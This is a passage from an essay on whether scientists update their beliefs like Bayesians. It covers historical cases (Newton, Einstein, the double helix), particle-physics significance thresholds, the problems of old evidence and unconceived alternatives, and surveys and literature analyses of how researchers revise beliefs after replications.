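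Mayo also objects that 0.003 is far too low, because the failed prediction showed only that nobody had ruled out tidal friction, and there was no positive evidence yet that friction was to blame. This objection seems wrong for anyone who has a degree of belief in Newton's theory at all. The theory and the assumption together contradict the observation, so a person who remains 90 percent sure of the theory must be at least 90 percent sure that the assumption is false.

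Her argument about how scientists settle such disputes is stronger. In 1919, one set of eclipse photographs disagreed with Einstein's prediction for the bending of starlight, and Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. His belief in Einstein persuaded nobody and made Newton's defenders more suspicious. The persuasive evidence was a detailed analysis of the photographs showing that the mirror was at fault. A Bayesian can easily treat that analysis as evidence about the mirror. But if the astronomers had relied on Dorling's calculation, mainly those who already favored Einstein would have blamed the mirror, and the astronomers wanted evidence that would persuade both sides.

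Hindsight remains the main weakness. Dorling's calculations can make even odd-looking reactions rational. General relativity agreed almost exactly with the measured orbit of Mercury, and the physicist Robert Dicke counted this as mild evidence against it. Dicke expected astronomers to revise their figure by several seconds of arc, as they had often done before, and his own theory predicted a slightly different value. Dorling's arithmetic supports Dicke's reaction. Because the method can justify so many reactions, someone should set the numbers before knowing which theory won. Coders could score the DNA evidence without knowing the models' names or which one succeeded, but nobody seems to have tried this. Even Hooper, who wants scientists to write down their priors, had to recall his own for a gamma-ray signal some 15 years later.

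### Where a scientist's priors might come from

In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, Salmon looks for a source of priors in the work of Thomas Kuhn, the historian who argued that no proof can settle the choice between two fundamental theories. Kuhn listed five things scientists want from a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He thought that scientists who accepted all five would still weigh them differently, and so would follow different rules. Salmon replies that they could all be following the same rule, Bayes' theorem, but using different numbers in it.

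On Salmon's reading, simplicity and consistency mostly affect the prior. A theory that contradicts itself gets a prior of zero, and one that contradicts well-tested laws gets a very low one. Fruitfulness works partly through the prior, since a theory that unifies many facts is more plausible, and partly through surprising predictions that come true. Scope doesn't fit this scheme, and Salmon leaves it out. Newton's laws cover more than Kepler's laws of planetary motion, so they have more ways to be wrong, yet physicists prefer them. Choosing a theory to work with is therefore not the same as choosing the most probable one.

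Salmon wants a scientist's prior for a hypothesis to be their best estimate of how often hypotheses of the same kind have succeeded. This is an attractive way to keep moods and grudges out of science, though two scientists may disagree about what counts as the same kind. Mayo reports that Kuhn also doubted whether eventual agreement among scientists shows that the evidence has overcome their personal differences, since social pressure can produce agreement too.

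Priors also influence which evidence scientists collect. Physicists could make steady electric currents from 1800, but until 1820 nobody noticed that a current moves a compass needle. Salmon mentions the suggestion that few had tried the experiment because their philosophy of nature led them to expect no effect.

### Why physicists believed one strong signal and not two others

Particle physics is a better test, because physicists publish the strength of their evidence before anyone knows the outcome. Hooper discusses the Higgs boson, the photon excess of 2016, and DAMA, an underground experiment whose event rate rises and falls over the year, as it might if the Earth were moving through a cloud of dark matter.

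| Signal | Reported strength | Physicists' reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson, 2012 | 4.9 and 5.0 standard deviations in two experiments | Accepted almost at once |
| Photon excess at 750 GeV, 2016 | About 4.6, combined | Even odds at best |
| DAMA's yearly cycle | 8.9 | Very few believe it is dark matter |

Hooper attributes much of the difference between the first two to priors. But the number of standard deviations isn't a Bayes factor, and a large excess can even be evidence against a new particle. In *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, Lyons (2013) imagines an experiment that should record 1 event if there is no new particle and 10 if there is. If it records 10, the excess is 5.2 standard deviations and the Bayes factor for the particle is over a million. With ten times the data, the expected counts are 10 and 100. If the experiment then records 31, the excess is 5.3 standard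 deviations, but the Bayes factor is about 100 million against the particle, because 31 events are far less probable when 100 are expected than when 10 are.

Besides priors, another reason to discount a strong signal is the trials factor, the allowance for having looked in many places. At 750 GeV the two collider experiments reported signals of 3.9 and 3.4 standard deviations, but these fell to 2.1 and 1.6 after each team allowed for all the other masses it had searched. Hooper gets a combined 4.6 standard deviations by multiplying the chance probability from one experiment, with this allowance, by the probability from the other without it. This overstates the significance, because many different pairs of probabilities have a product this small. Chance would produce such a small product about 7 times in 100,000, which corresponds to 3.8 standard deviations.

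Fowlie (2016), in *Bayes-factor of the ATLAS diphoton excess*, calculated the Bayes factor directly from the data of ATLAS, the experiment with the stronger signal. At the height of the excitement, it was only 7.7 in favor of a new particle. This figure already accounts for the search over many masses, because a theory that allows a wide range of masses gives little probability to each one. It doesn't account for the collider's thousands of other searches. Fowlie found a factor of about 40 with priors that favored heavier and broader particles, and a factor of 0.7 after more data arrived.

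With a factor of 7.7, a physicist who ended at even odds must have started at about 1 to 8, which is not very skeptical. One who started at 1 percent would have reached 7 percent. The muted reaction to the photon excess is therefore weaker evidence about priors than Hooper's comparison suggests, because most of the excess's apparent strength came from looking in many places. The Higgs signal was still strong after the same correction. Priors probably had more effect on how quickly physicists called the new particle the Higgs boson.

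Neither chance nor a trials factor can explain DAMA's result of 8.9 standard deviations. Hooper thinks the most likely explanation is an unknown fault or background effect, because other dark matter experiments found nothing. Suppose a physicist gives a 1 percent chance to some unnoticed seasonal effect that would produce the same cycle without dark matter. Her Bayes factor for dark matter can't exceed about 100, however many more years the detector runs, and the other experiments' results can easily outweigh that. For her, 8.9 standard deviations is little stronger as evidence than 5. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) suggests that systematic error becomes a greater concern than chance at around 3 standard deviations.

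The usual threshold of 5 standard deviations mixes all these considerations together. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) describes it as a convention based on experience with trials factors and systematic errors, and not as something physicists derived from first principles. Lyons adds what he calls a "subconscious Bayes factor", meaning that physicists demand more evidence for claims they find implausible. He suggests separate thresholds for different searches, to start a discussion:

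| Search | Surprise if true | Places to look | Systematic worries | Standard deviations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | None | One | None | 3 |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Many masses | Medium | 5 |
| Gravitational waves | None | Enormously many | Yes | 7 |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | One | Yes | More than 8 |

Physicists demanded 7 standard deviations of evidence for gravitational waves, although everyone expected the waves to exist. An observer who saw only this threshold might wrongly conclude that physicists had thought the waves very improbable.

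### Evidence that everyone already had

Watson went from his two-chain model to the double helix in only a few days, and the evidence didn't change in that time. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had already reported that certain bases occur in equal amounts. Watson found the new model by moving cardboard cutouts of the bases around until he saw that two pairs had the same shape. The jump from 0.32 to 0.97 therefore came from evidence he already had and a hypothesis he had only just thought of, and Bayes' theorem has trouble handling either one.

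Glymour set out the first difficulty in 1980, and his example was Mercury. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that its orbit shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory can explain. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity gives the right figure, and physicists took this as strong support. But a physicist in 1915 was already certain of the shift. Its probability was 1, and it was also 1 given any theory she took seriously, so

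$$P(T\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid T)\,P(T)}{P(E)}=\frac{1\times P(T)}{1}=P(T)$$

On this reckoning, some of the best evidence for general relativity gave it no support at all.

The philosopher Daniel Garber replied in 1983 that Einstein did learn something new in 1915, which was that his theory implied the shift. Standard Bayesian theory cannot represent this kind of learning, because it assumes that people already know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. Garber dropped that assumption and showed that a person could be unsure whether a theory implies a known fact, and become more confident in the theory on learning that it does. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, builds on this and calls the difficulty one of "new explanation of common knowledge".

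Garber had shown only that such a discovery can raise a theory's probability. In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson gave conditions under which it must. Suppose a physicist would give relativity a probability of 0.6 if it alone explained Mercury's orbit, 0.3 if Newton's theory could explain it too, 0.2 if neither could, and 0.05 if only Newton's could. The probabilities if relativity explains the orbit (0.6 and 0.3) are both higher than the probabilities if it doesn't (0.2 and 0.05). Learning that it does must therefore raise her probability for relativity, however likely she thinks it is that Newton's theory can explain the orbit.

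This describes Einstein in 1915 well, but it doesn't cover a student today who learns about the theory and its success with Mercury in the same lecture. She never knew about one without the other, yet she still counts Mercury as evidence. Jan Sprenger's reply, also from 2015, handles her case better. He has her set aside her knowledge that the shift occurs and ask how probable it would be if the theory were true, and if it were false. Mayo thinks this kind of exercise is very hard, and it can be. Nobody can really say what odds an astronomer would have given on the moon's acceleration before anyone had noticed it.

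When a theory makes definite numerical predictions, scientists routinely calculate how probable it makes data they already know. Fowlie, for example, calculated his Bayes factors when the data were already public, and took the likelihoods from the models without regard to his own certainty about the data. Old evidence is thus a serious problem for the claim that scientists' beliefs change by conditioning on what they learn, but a much smaller one for comparing theories by how well they predict the data.

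### Theories that nobody had listed

Conditioning redistributes probability among the hypotheses on a list but can't add a new one. The standard remedy is to include a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true, though nobody can say what the catch-all predicts.

Salmon has a good example from the history of light. In the early nineteenth century some physicists thought that light was a wave and others that it was a stream of particles. In 1831 David Brewster, who favored the particle theory, objected that the wave theory couldn't explain why certain gases block light of one very precise color while letting through colors almost identical to it. His own theory couldn't explain it either. Suppose a physicist gives the wave theory a prior of 0.7, the particle theory 0.2 and the catch-all 0.1, and thinks that either listed theory would give Brewster's dark lines a probability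 of only 0.01. Her conclusion depends on a likelihood that she can only guess:

| Likelihood of the lines under the catch-all | Wave | Particle | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| She leaves out the catch-all | 0.78 | 0.22 | – |

Without a catch-all hypothesis, the dark lines don't change the probability of either theory, because both account for them equally badly. Yet a result that fits neither theory should make physicists look for a third. Quantum theory eventually explained the lines, but nobody in 1831 could have listed it among the hypotheses. Salmon says that estimating the catch-all's likelihood means guessing the future history of science.

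Salmon's solution is to compare only the listed theories. The catch-all drops out of the ratio of their posteriors, and in every row of the table the wave theory stays 3.5 times as probable as the particle theory. But the ratio doesn't show whether both theories are probably false. When Galileo saw that Venus goes through a full range of phases, the ratio between Copernicus's system and Ptolemy's became infinite, because the phases were certain under one and impossible under the other. Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles a stationary Earth, predicted the phases just as well. It also explained why nobody could see the stars shift, as they would appear to if the Earth moved. He thinks Tycho's system was the best theory available until Newton.

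The philosopher Abner Shimony recommended giving the catch-all a fairly high probability, since science is hard and the right theory has often been one that nobody had yet thought of. Kyle Stanford called this the problem of unconceived alternatives in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported as well as their own, and that later scientists accepted. His main examples are Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann, who each defended a theory of heredity without considering whole classes of alternatives. If Stanford is right, the probability of 0.9 that Dorling gave Newton's theory was too high, because it left only 0.1 for all its rivals combined, including the ones nobody had thought of.

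The argument is weaker where scientists can list nearly all the possibilities. A chemist working out a structure knows which atoms it contains and how they can bond. Crick, for example, expected only a few arrangements of DNA to fit the X-ray data. Even so, Watson and Crick's first model and Pauling's both wrongly had three chains.

In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed a way to add theories, which they call open-minded Bayesianism. They leave the catch-all's probabilities open, as a set of possible values. When someone proposes a new theory, scientists give it part of the catch-all's probability, using a second rule that keeps the ratios among the old theories unchanged. The old evidence can then support the new theory. In the example of light, suppose the physicist takes 0.02 from the catch-all's original 0.1 and assigns it to a new theory. If the new theory gives the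 dark lines a probability of 0.9 and the rest of the catch-all gives them 0.01, the new theory ends at 0.65. The wave theory drops to 0.25, which is still 3.5 times the particle theory's probability.

This is probably the best available account, but its result depends heavily on the 0.02. If the physicist had reserved 0.002 instead, the new theory would have ended with a probability of only 0.15. She also has to choose the number after seeing how well the theory fits the evidence, so she can easily cheat without meaning to. Historians who reconstruct past episodes face the same temptation.

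The second rule also implies that Bayes' theorem can't do everything. Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian statistics*, argue that no refinement will remove the need for such steps. Scientists use a model until it fails, then build a new one that addresses the failure. No one can list all future models in advance, so no single set of probabilities can cover the whole process. Gelman and Yao still use Bayesian methods, partly because a bad result shows them where a model needs to change.

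Each lab in a scientific community decides separately how much probability to give a new theory. One lab may assign 0.02 to a competitor's idea, another 0.002, and a third may refuse to consider it. Shared evidence can still bring the first two labs' probabilities together, but it can't affect the third's until that lab adds the theory to its list of hypotheses.

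## Experiments and surveys on how researchers change their minds

An experimenter can ask scientists for their priors, which a historian has to guess, then present the evidence and ask again. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, did this with 1,096 psychologists, all graduate students or more senior. Each read summaries of three published social psychology findings that groups of laboratories were about to repeat on a large scale. For each finding, they estimated the true effect in Cohen's *d* (the difference between two groups in standard deviations) and gave the probability that it was more than trivial, with "trivial" defined as below 0.1.

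Between 12 and 18 months later, when the replication results were public, the same people read summaries of those results and answered again. McDiarmid reminded them of the original findings but not of their own earlier answers. At the start, some randomly chosen participants had also predicted how they would react to various possible results.

| Average probability that the effect is not trivial | Before | After | Their own prediction | Bayesian model |
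|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication should have lowered it | 63% | 28% | 31% | 5% |
| Replication should have raised it | 68% | 80% | 70% | 97% |

The psychologists changed their beliefs in the right direction, and by a lot when a replication failed, but less than the model did. If we take the averages at face value, they treated the failures as evidence with a Bayes factor of about 4 against the effect, while the model's figure is about 32. For the successes, the two figures are about 2 and 18. McDiarmid calculated the model's answer for each person before averaging, so the gap doesn't come from average opinion lagging behind individual opinions.

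A version of the study later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, with the same main results. In *Can scientists change their minds?*, a commentary on the article, Gordon and Pfeiffer (2021) report less updating than the Bayesian model would justify. The two versions differ slightly on how well people predicted their own reactions. In the dissertation, people changed their beliefs somewhat more than they had expected to, whereas UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021), an announcement from a co-author's university, describes them as good at making these predictions.

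### How much of the gap is distrust?

McDiarmid's model treats each person's prior as a bell curve. The person's best guess sets the middle of the curve, and her probability that the effect exceeds 0.1 sets its width. The replication supplies a second bell curve, centered on its estimate *r* with a width equal to its standard error *e*. If the prior has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the posterior mean is an average of the two, weighted by precision:

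$$\frac{m/s^2+r/e^2}{1/s^2+1/e^2}$$

In McDiarmid's example, a psychologist guesses that the effect size *d* is 0.25 and is 85 percent sure that it exceeds 0.1, which makes *s*, the standard deviation of her prior, about 0.145. The replication finds an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. Her posterior mean is 0.07, and her probability that *d* exceeds 0.1 should fall from 85 to 27 percent.

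This calculation assumes that the replication measured exactly the same effect as the original study. In one replication, participants clicked on a map on a screen, while the original participants marked a map on paper. The original researchers thought this might matter, because "up" on an upright screen can suggest "good". A reader who agrees should allow for some difference between the two effects. The table below adds this allowance to the model as a standard deviation in units of *d*. The first row is McDiarmid's example, and the others are invented.

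| Prior for a non-trivial effect | Best guess | Replication finds | Full trust | Allowance of 0.05 | Allowance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.25 | 0.05 ± 0.05 | 27% | 43% | 61% |
| 63% | 0.15 | 0.00 ± 0.03 | under 0.1% | 7% | 27% |
| 68% | 0.25 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | over 99.9% | 96% | 85% |
| 68% | 0.25 | 0.50 ± 0.03 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A small allowance of 0.1 is enough to raise the probability of an effect from near zero to 27 percent, about where McDiarmid's participants ended up. It also explains a cautious reaction to a replication that found a small effect, but not to one that found a large effect.

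McDiarmid tried to control for trust by looking only at cases where participants rated a replication as high quality with only minor differences in context. Those participants still ended at 17 percent when the model predicted 4, and at 83 percent when it predicted 98. This is decent evidence of real under-updating, but "minor differences" was the best rating available for context, and an allowance of 0.1 is arguably a minor difference. McDiarmid accepts that distrust may explain part of the gap.

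He also considers whether the bell curves were too wide, and finds that they would have to be about 2.75 times narrower for the psychologists' updating to match the model. That seems unlikely, because the psychologist in his example would then have been 99.8 percent sure at the start that the effect exceeded 0.1, but she said she was 85 percent sure.

### Looking for motivated reasoning

Scientists might also under-update because they want to be right, and earlier research gave some reason to expect this. McDiarmid cites Michael Mahoney's 1977 peer-review experiment as evidence that scientists are more critical of manuscripts with unwelcome findings, and a 1993 paper by Jonathan Koehler as evidence that they rate studies more highly when the results support their views.

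A reviewer can be right to rate a study lower because it contradicts a theory he believes. Suppose he is 90 percent sure of the theory and 80 percent sure that the study is sound. A sound study gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, and a flawed one is right half the time. If the study supports the theory, Bayes' theorem raises his probability that it is sound to 87 percent. If it contradicts the theory, that probability falls to 59 percent. An experiment on quality ratings would make this reviewer look biased even though he updated correctly.

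His belief in the theory should meanwhile fall from 90 to 66 percent. It would be an error, though, to lower his trust in the study to 59 percent first and then weigh the result by that figure. His belief in the theory would then fall only to 76 percent, because he would have counted his surprise at the result twice. Researchers can't tell from quality ratings alone whether a reviewer has done this, so McDiarmid's decision to measure beliefs as well was an improvement.

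McDiarmid found little sign of motivated reasoning. The participants who made predictions rated the replications' methods before and after seeing the results. When a replication went against an effect, people who had believed strongly in the effect didn't find more differences in context than before. In one analysis they were slightly less likely to raise their rating of the replication's quality, but this was no longer statistically significant once McDiarmid controlled for the first rating.

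People who wanted a finding to hold up lowered their probability more after a failed replication, mostly because they had started higher. But among people with the same prior, each step on a five-point scale of personal investment was associated with a final probability about 2 points higher. Those who strongly wanted the effect to be real therefore ended about 4 points higher than those with no preference, a small difference compared with the 23 points between the average answer and the model. Self-rated expertise in confirmation bias made no difference. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about intellectual humility updated slightly more.

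However, these psychologists were mostly judging other people's work. McDiarmid also cites a 2012 study by Orestis Panagiotou and John Ioannidis that comes closer to testing researchers on their own findings. Among people reading a meta-analysis with mixed results, those who had written significant studies were more likely than methodologists to believe in a strong association. So McDiarmid's reassuring result may not extend to people whose reputation depends on the finding. McDiarmid's participants could also have guessed that the study was about belief change and tried to look open-minded.

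### Two significant results out of four

In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) gave social and experimental psychologists a problem with a calculable answer. They asked the psychologists to imagine a theory with a 50 percent chance of being correct, and to estimate how likely it was to be correct after four new experiments tested it and some gave statistically significant results.

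A first survey in 2014 had 505 participants, and a second in 2022 had 1,334. Participants in the second were told that each experiment had a 5 percent chance of a significant result if the theory was false (the significance level) and a 50 percent chance if it was true (the power).

A significant result is then ten times as probable if the theory is true, so it multiplies the odds by 10. A nonsignificant result multiplies them by 0.50/0.95, or 0.53. Two of each give a Bayes factor of about 28, and the theory's probability rises to 97 percent. It rises because a true theory fails half its tests on average when power is 50 percent, while a false theory would rarely pass two out of four. This surprises most people, because a theory that failed half its tests sounds like a bad one.

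The psychologists' average answers were 49 percent in the first survey and 47 percent in the second. Van den Akker and colleagues compared each person's answers with Bayes' theorem and with three simpler rules. Under deterministic vote counting, a person accepts the theory if most of the experiments were significant, rejects it if most were not, and answers 50 percent for a tie. Under proportional vote counting, the probability is the share of experiments that were significant. Under the averaging rule, it is the midpoint between that share and the prior.

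| Significant results out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer, 2014 | 25% | 33% | 49% | 66% | 73% |
| Average answer, 2022 | 24% | 34% | 47% | 61% | 71% |
| Deterministic vote counting | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Proportional vote counting | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Averaging with the prior | 25% | 38% | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| Bayes, 5% false positives | 7% | 59% | 97% | 99.8% | 99.99% |
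| Bayes, 30% false positives | 21% | 38% | 59% | 77% | 89% |

The averaging rule is within 5 points of the average answer everywhere. Van den Akker and colleagues counted an individual as using a rule only if it was at least three times as probable as the other rules combined. By that standard, 22 percent of the 2022 participants used averaging, 5 percent used one of the two kinds of vote counting, and 2 percent used Bayes' theorem. Another 47 percent didn't clearly fit any rule. The remaining 25 percent gave answers that went down at some point as the number of significant results went up, which is hard to defend on any theory of evidence.

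In their abstract, van den Akker and colleagues conclude that many psychologists overestimate the evidence for a theory when at least one result is significant. But with the numbers in the 2022 survey, the average answer was too high only when no result was significant, and too low in the other four cases. The conclusion fits a little better if the experiments have more power. Participants in 2014 had to supply their own figure for power, and the most common was 80 percent. At 80 percent power, one significant result out of four gives the theory a 13 percent probability, so the average answer of 33 percent is too high, but the average answers for two or more significant results are still too low.

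### A Bayesian who expects false positives

To check the conclusion that only 2 percent of psychologists reason like Bayesians, the last row of the table shows the effect of assuming that a false theory produces significant results 30 percent of the time, with everything else unchanged. A significant result then multiplies the odds that the theory is true by only 1.7, and a nonsignificant one multiplies them by 0.71. After two significant results out of four, the probability that the theory is true is 59 percent.

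These answers are much closer to what the psychologists said, with the typical distance from the 2022 averages falling from 34 points to 12. The classification couldn't reflect this because its only Bayesian category used the official 5 percent. A participant who did the Bayesian calculation perfectly with 30 percent would have been classified as an averager or a vote counter.

Psychologists have reasons, including p-hacking, to expect a false positive rate above 5 percent, and an informal poll suggests that they do discount published results. In *How failed replications change our effect size estimates*, Said (2014) told readers of his blog about a published effect of 0.5 and found that most researchers put the true effect nearer 0.2. A Bayesian would give that answer if she had expected no effect and gave the study 40 percent of the weight.

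But the survey data count against p-hacking as the main explanation. In 2022, van den Akker and colleagues told half the participants that the researchers had preregistered the replications, fixing the design and analysis in advance, and had kept to the plan. This should have brought the false-positive rate back towards 5 percent, yet those participants believed the theory no more than the others did. Perhaps they didn't trust preregistration, since 34 percent of them still had p-hacking in mind, compared with 38 percent of the others. P-hacking is even less able to explain the answers of people who said they had not considered it. According to the study's regression, a typical member of this group still gave the theory only about 49 percent after two significant results out of four.

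A better reason to use a higher figure, unrelated to misconduct, is that false theories in real psychology often predict real effects that have some other cause. The official calculation assumes that the effects a false theory predicts don't exist. Three of the four imaginary experiments were conceptual replications, which test the theory by a different method, and rival theories might well predict the same results. If a real effect were present in 56 percent of experiments even when the theory was false, honest researchers using a 5 percent significance level would get significant results 30 percent of the time. Readers would then be right to call two successes out of four weak support.

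The as-if reading, which requires only that opinions move as though people had updated, is still possible, but it fits the data too easily. A Bayesian with a prior of 44 percent and a false-positive rate of 37 percent would match all five averages from 2022 to within about 1.3 points. Nobody measured either number, however, and the survey had told participants to start from 50 percent. This illustrates the old worry that some set of priors and likelihoods will fit almost anything. Van den Akker and colleagues also asked participants which strategy they had used, and the answers largely agreed with the classification. These accounts favor the simple rules too, though they bear more on how people reasoned than on how their opinions moved.

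A larger set of experiments would distinguish the two explanations, as van den Akker and colleagues suggest. If 20 of 40 experiments were significant, someone who averages would still say 50 percent, while a Bayesian who expects 30 percent false positives would say 97 percent. Surveyors could also ask people how often they would expect a significant result if the theory were false. The 2014 survey asked for the power people had in mind, which is only one of the two probabilities needed to calculate the Bayes factor.

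### When researchers collect the data themselves

*How do scientists update their beliefs?* (Protzko and Simons, 2019) describes a study of scientists who were running replications themselves, whereas people in both of the studies above read about evidence that somebody else had produced. The scientists were members of six multi-laboratory projects. They stated their belief in the original effect and estimated its size three times: before collecting data, after seeing their own laboratory's result, and after seeing the results from all the laboratories.

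A later conference abstract, *How do Researchers Update Their Beliefs?*, reports that 214 scientists changed their beliefs too much. Their belief in the hypothesis fell sharply when a result was statistically nonsignificant, and the size of the effect made little difference. The abstract gives no figures for the size of these changes and doesn't explain how the optimal change was determined. Simons's *Curriculum Vitae* of September 2024 lists no paper on this study, which therefore deserves less weight than the other two.

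A hypothetical example illustrates the reported mistake. A laboratory tests 50 people in each of two groups and gets an effect of 0.3, which is nonsignificant (p = 0.13). If the true effect is either 0.4 or zero, the Bayes factor is 2.7 in favor of 0.4, and the scientist should become more confident that the effect exists. An estimate of 0.05 would also be nonsignificant, but its Bayes factor is 4.5 against the effect. Someone who reacts to both results in the same way is responding to the label "nonsignificant" and ignoring most of the information in the data.

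McDiarmid's participants changed their beliefs too little, whereas these scientists changed theirs too much, possibly because the evidence differed in strength. McDiarmid's replications were very large, some with around 7,000 participants, so the correct change in belief was extreme and easy to fall short of. A single laboratory's result is much weaker evidence and easy to overreact to. This would be the same pattern of overreacting to weak signals and underreacting to strong ones that economists have looked for in other people. This explanation is only a guess, because the abstract doesn't separate scientists' reactions to their own data from their reactions to the combined results.

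In *Many analysts, one data set*, 29 teams separately analyzed the same records to find out whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found that they do, with a statistically significant effect, and nine found no significant effect. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89, which means slightly lower odds of a card for darker-skinned players, to 2.93, which means almost three times the odds. The analysts' prior beliefs didn't readily explain these differences, which suggests that the teams weren't simply finding what they expected. But the differences are a problem for the theorems about shared evidence, which assume that people with the same data agree on what the data show.

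In another project, 120 teams analyzed a data set on whether religious people report higher well-being, and all but three found that they do. About a year later, Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2024) surveyed the teams for *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, and 42 replied. Of those teams, 74 percent had thought the hypothesis likely before seeing the data, and 95 percent thought so afterwards. On a four-point scale, 45 percent moved up, 10 percent moved down and 45 percent did not change.

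The teams that found larger effects were not more convinced at the end than those that found smaller ones. This is only weak evidence that they failed to update. Nearly all the teams found similar effects, so their results gave them little reason to end up with different beliefs, and a team that started at the top of the scale could not report a stronger belief afterward. Sarafoglou and colleagues present the data as a demonstration of their questionnaire.

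### Beyond psychology

Most of this evidence comes from psychologists or concerns psychological findings, and psychologists may not be typical of researchers. McDiarmid notes that three earlier replication projects had confirmed only 55 percent of 51 prominent findings in their field. Psychologists who saw this happen have good reason to quickly stop believing in an effect when a replication fails. They may also have become slow to believe any single result, including a successful replication, which would fit the small increase in belief in McDiarmid's study.

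*The role of replication studies in ecology* asked 437 researchers whether an effect needs a successful replication before they believe or trust it. Forty-three percent said yes, 11 percent said no and 46 percent said maybe. A Bayesian with a low prior and a high threshold for belief could also say yes, so it is hard to infer from these answers how a researcher would react to a particular result.

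The ecologists' reasons are more informative. Asked what else makes a finding believable, they mentioned the study's design in 242 comments, its statistics in 53, and consistency with existing knowledge, which is roughly what a Bayesian would call the prior, in 61. They mentioned reputation in 66. A researcher's reputation can be fair evidence that her work is careful, and a Bayesian may use it. But a field that relies on reputation can also agree on something false, like N-rays, and a survey of what people find believable can't show whether their reliance on reputation is justified.

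## What the published record shows about how claims gain acceptance

Surveys and experiments measure what researchers say they believe at one moment, while the published record covers decades of work by thousands of laboratories whose members had careers at stake. The record rarely shows how confident those researchers were, so it is mainly useful for testing the as-if reading.

### Chains of statements about molecules

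Rzhetsky, Iossifov and colleagues (2006), in *Microparadigms*, analyzed 3.3 million statements about how molecules affect one another, such as "protein A activates gene B". The text-mining program GeneWays had extracted them from 78 journals. The team ordered the statements about each pair of molecules by date, which gave 2.5 million chains. The correlation between neighboring statements in a chain was 0.9857.

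A community of Bayesians with good instruments would agree this closely, since all the statements in a chain concern the same molecules. But so would scientists who merely copied one another. To separate the possible causes, Rzhetsky and colleagues fitted a model of how each statement comes about:

1. Two molecules either usually interact or usually don't, with some exceptions.
2. A scientist either repeats an earlier claim or runs an experiment, which can give a false positive or a false negative. She discards some negative results.
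3. She interprets her result in light of earlier statements. Her own experiment has a weight of 1, and each earlier statement has a weight called its momentum.
4. She publishes her interpretation, and it influences the next scientist.

The estimated momentum was above zero but below 0.1, and statements on the majority side of a chain weighed more than those on the minority side. The statements therefore aren't independent, and a reader can't simply multiply their Bayes factors. But each scientist trusted her own result at least ten times as much as any single published one. If the weights add up, it would take more than ten unanimous papers to outweigh her own experiment, but the average chain has only 1.3 statements.

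Plain repetition may be a bigger problem. The team checked 200 statements about fruit flies by hand and found that only 107 rested on original experiments. A reader who treated all 200 as separate evidence would have counted nearly twice as many experiments as there were.

Following earlier papers can be reasonable. Richardson et al. (2025) describe a diner whose own evidence favors one burger restaurant, but who sees two people choose another. If she assumes their evidence is as good as hers, she should follow them, and the next diner will see an even larger majority. Economists call this an information cascade.

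Suppose that experiments give the right answer 80 percent of the time, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each team publishes only its conclusion. If the first two teams agree, a third team with the opposite result should side with them, and so should every later team, whatever its own result. About 6 percent of such sequences of teams settle on the wrong answer, and further experiments never correct it. If the teams published their raw results instead, later teams could combine them and would eventually reach the right answer.

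The biologists in these chains deferred far less than that, but Rzhetsky and colleagues calculated that the momentum was still too high to give a chain the best chance of ending at the right answer. In *Microparadigms in cell biology?*, Ganguli quotes Rzhetsky as saying that "dependence between statements is too strong". A scientist can be right to let earlier papers affect what she believes, yet still make the record less useful by publishing that belief instead of what her experiment showed.

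The model did not establish whether the statements were mostly true. Fewer than 5 percent of them were negative, and the data fitted two different explanations. In the "optimists' universe", experiments are wrong less than 5 percent of the time and most positive statements are true. In the "pessimists' universe", experiments are wrong more than 90 percent of the time and most positive statements are false. The model gave the pessimists' universe a probability of 0.73 and the optimists' 0.27.

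These numbers are less alarming than they look because the two universes are nearly mirror images. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout turns an experiment that is wrong 5 percent of the time into one that is wrong 95 percent of the time, but leaves the published statements unchanged. We can hardly tell the two universes apart without checking the claims against something outside the text.

### When teams share authors

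*Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) carried out such a check on 51,292 other published claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a human gene. It compared them with results from LINCS L1000, a program in which robots measured the effects of thousands of drugs on cells. A claim counted as replicated if the robots' combined result went in the same direction. The paper estimated how often this would happen by chance by shuffling the robots' results.

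Overall, 55.6 percent of the claims replicated, compared with 50.3 percent expected by chance. The margin is small, but if the pessimists were right, the published claims should have done worse than chance. One reason for the low figure is that many drug effects vary with dose and cell type. Only 41 percent of the effects held up across the robots' experimental conditions, and Danchev and colleagues used these for their main comparisons. Among them, claims from a single paper replicated 19.0 percent more often than chance, and claims with about seven supporting papers replicated 45.5 percent more often (95% interval 21.8 to 74.2).

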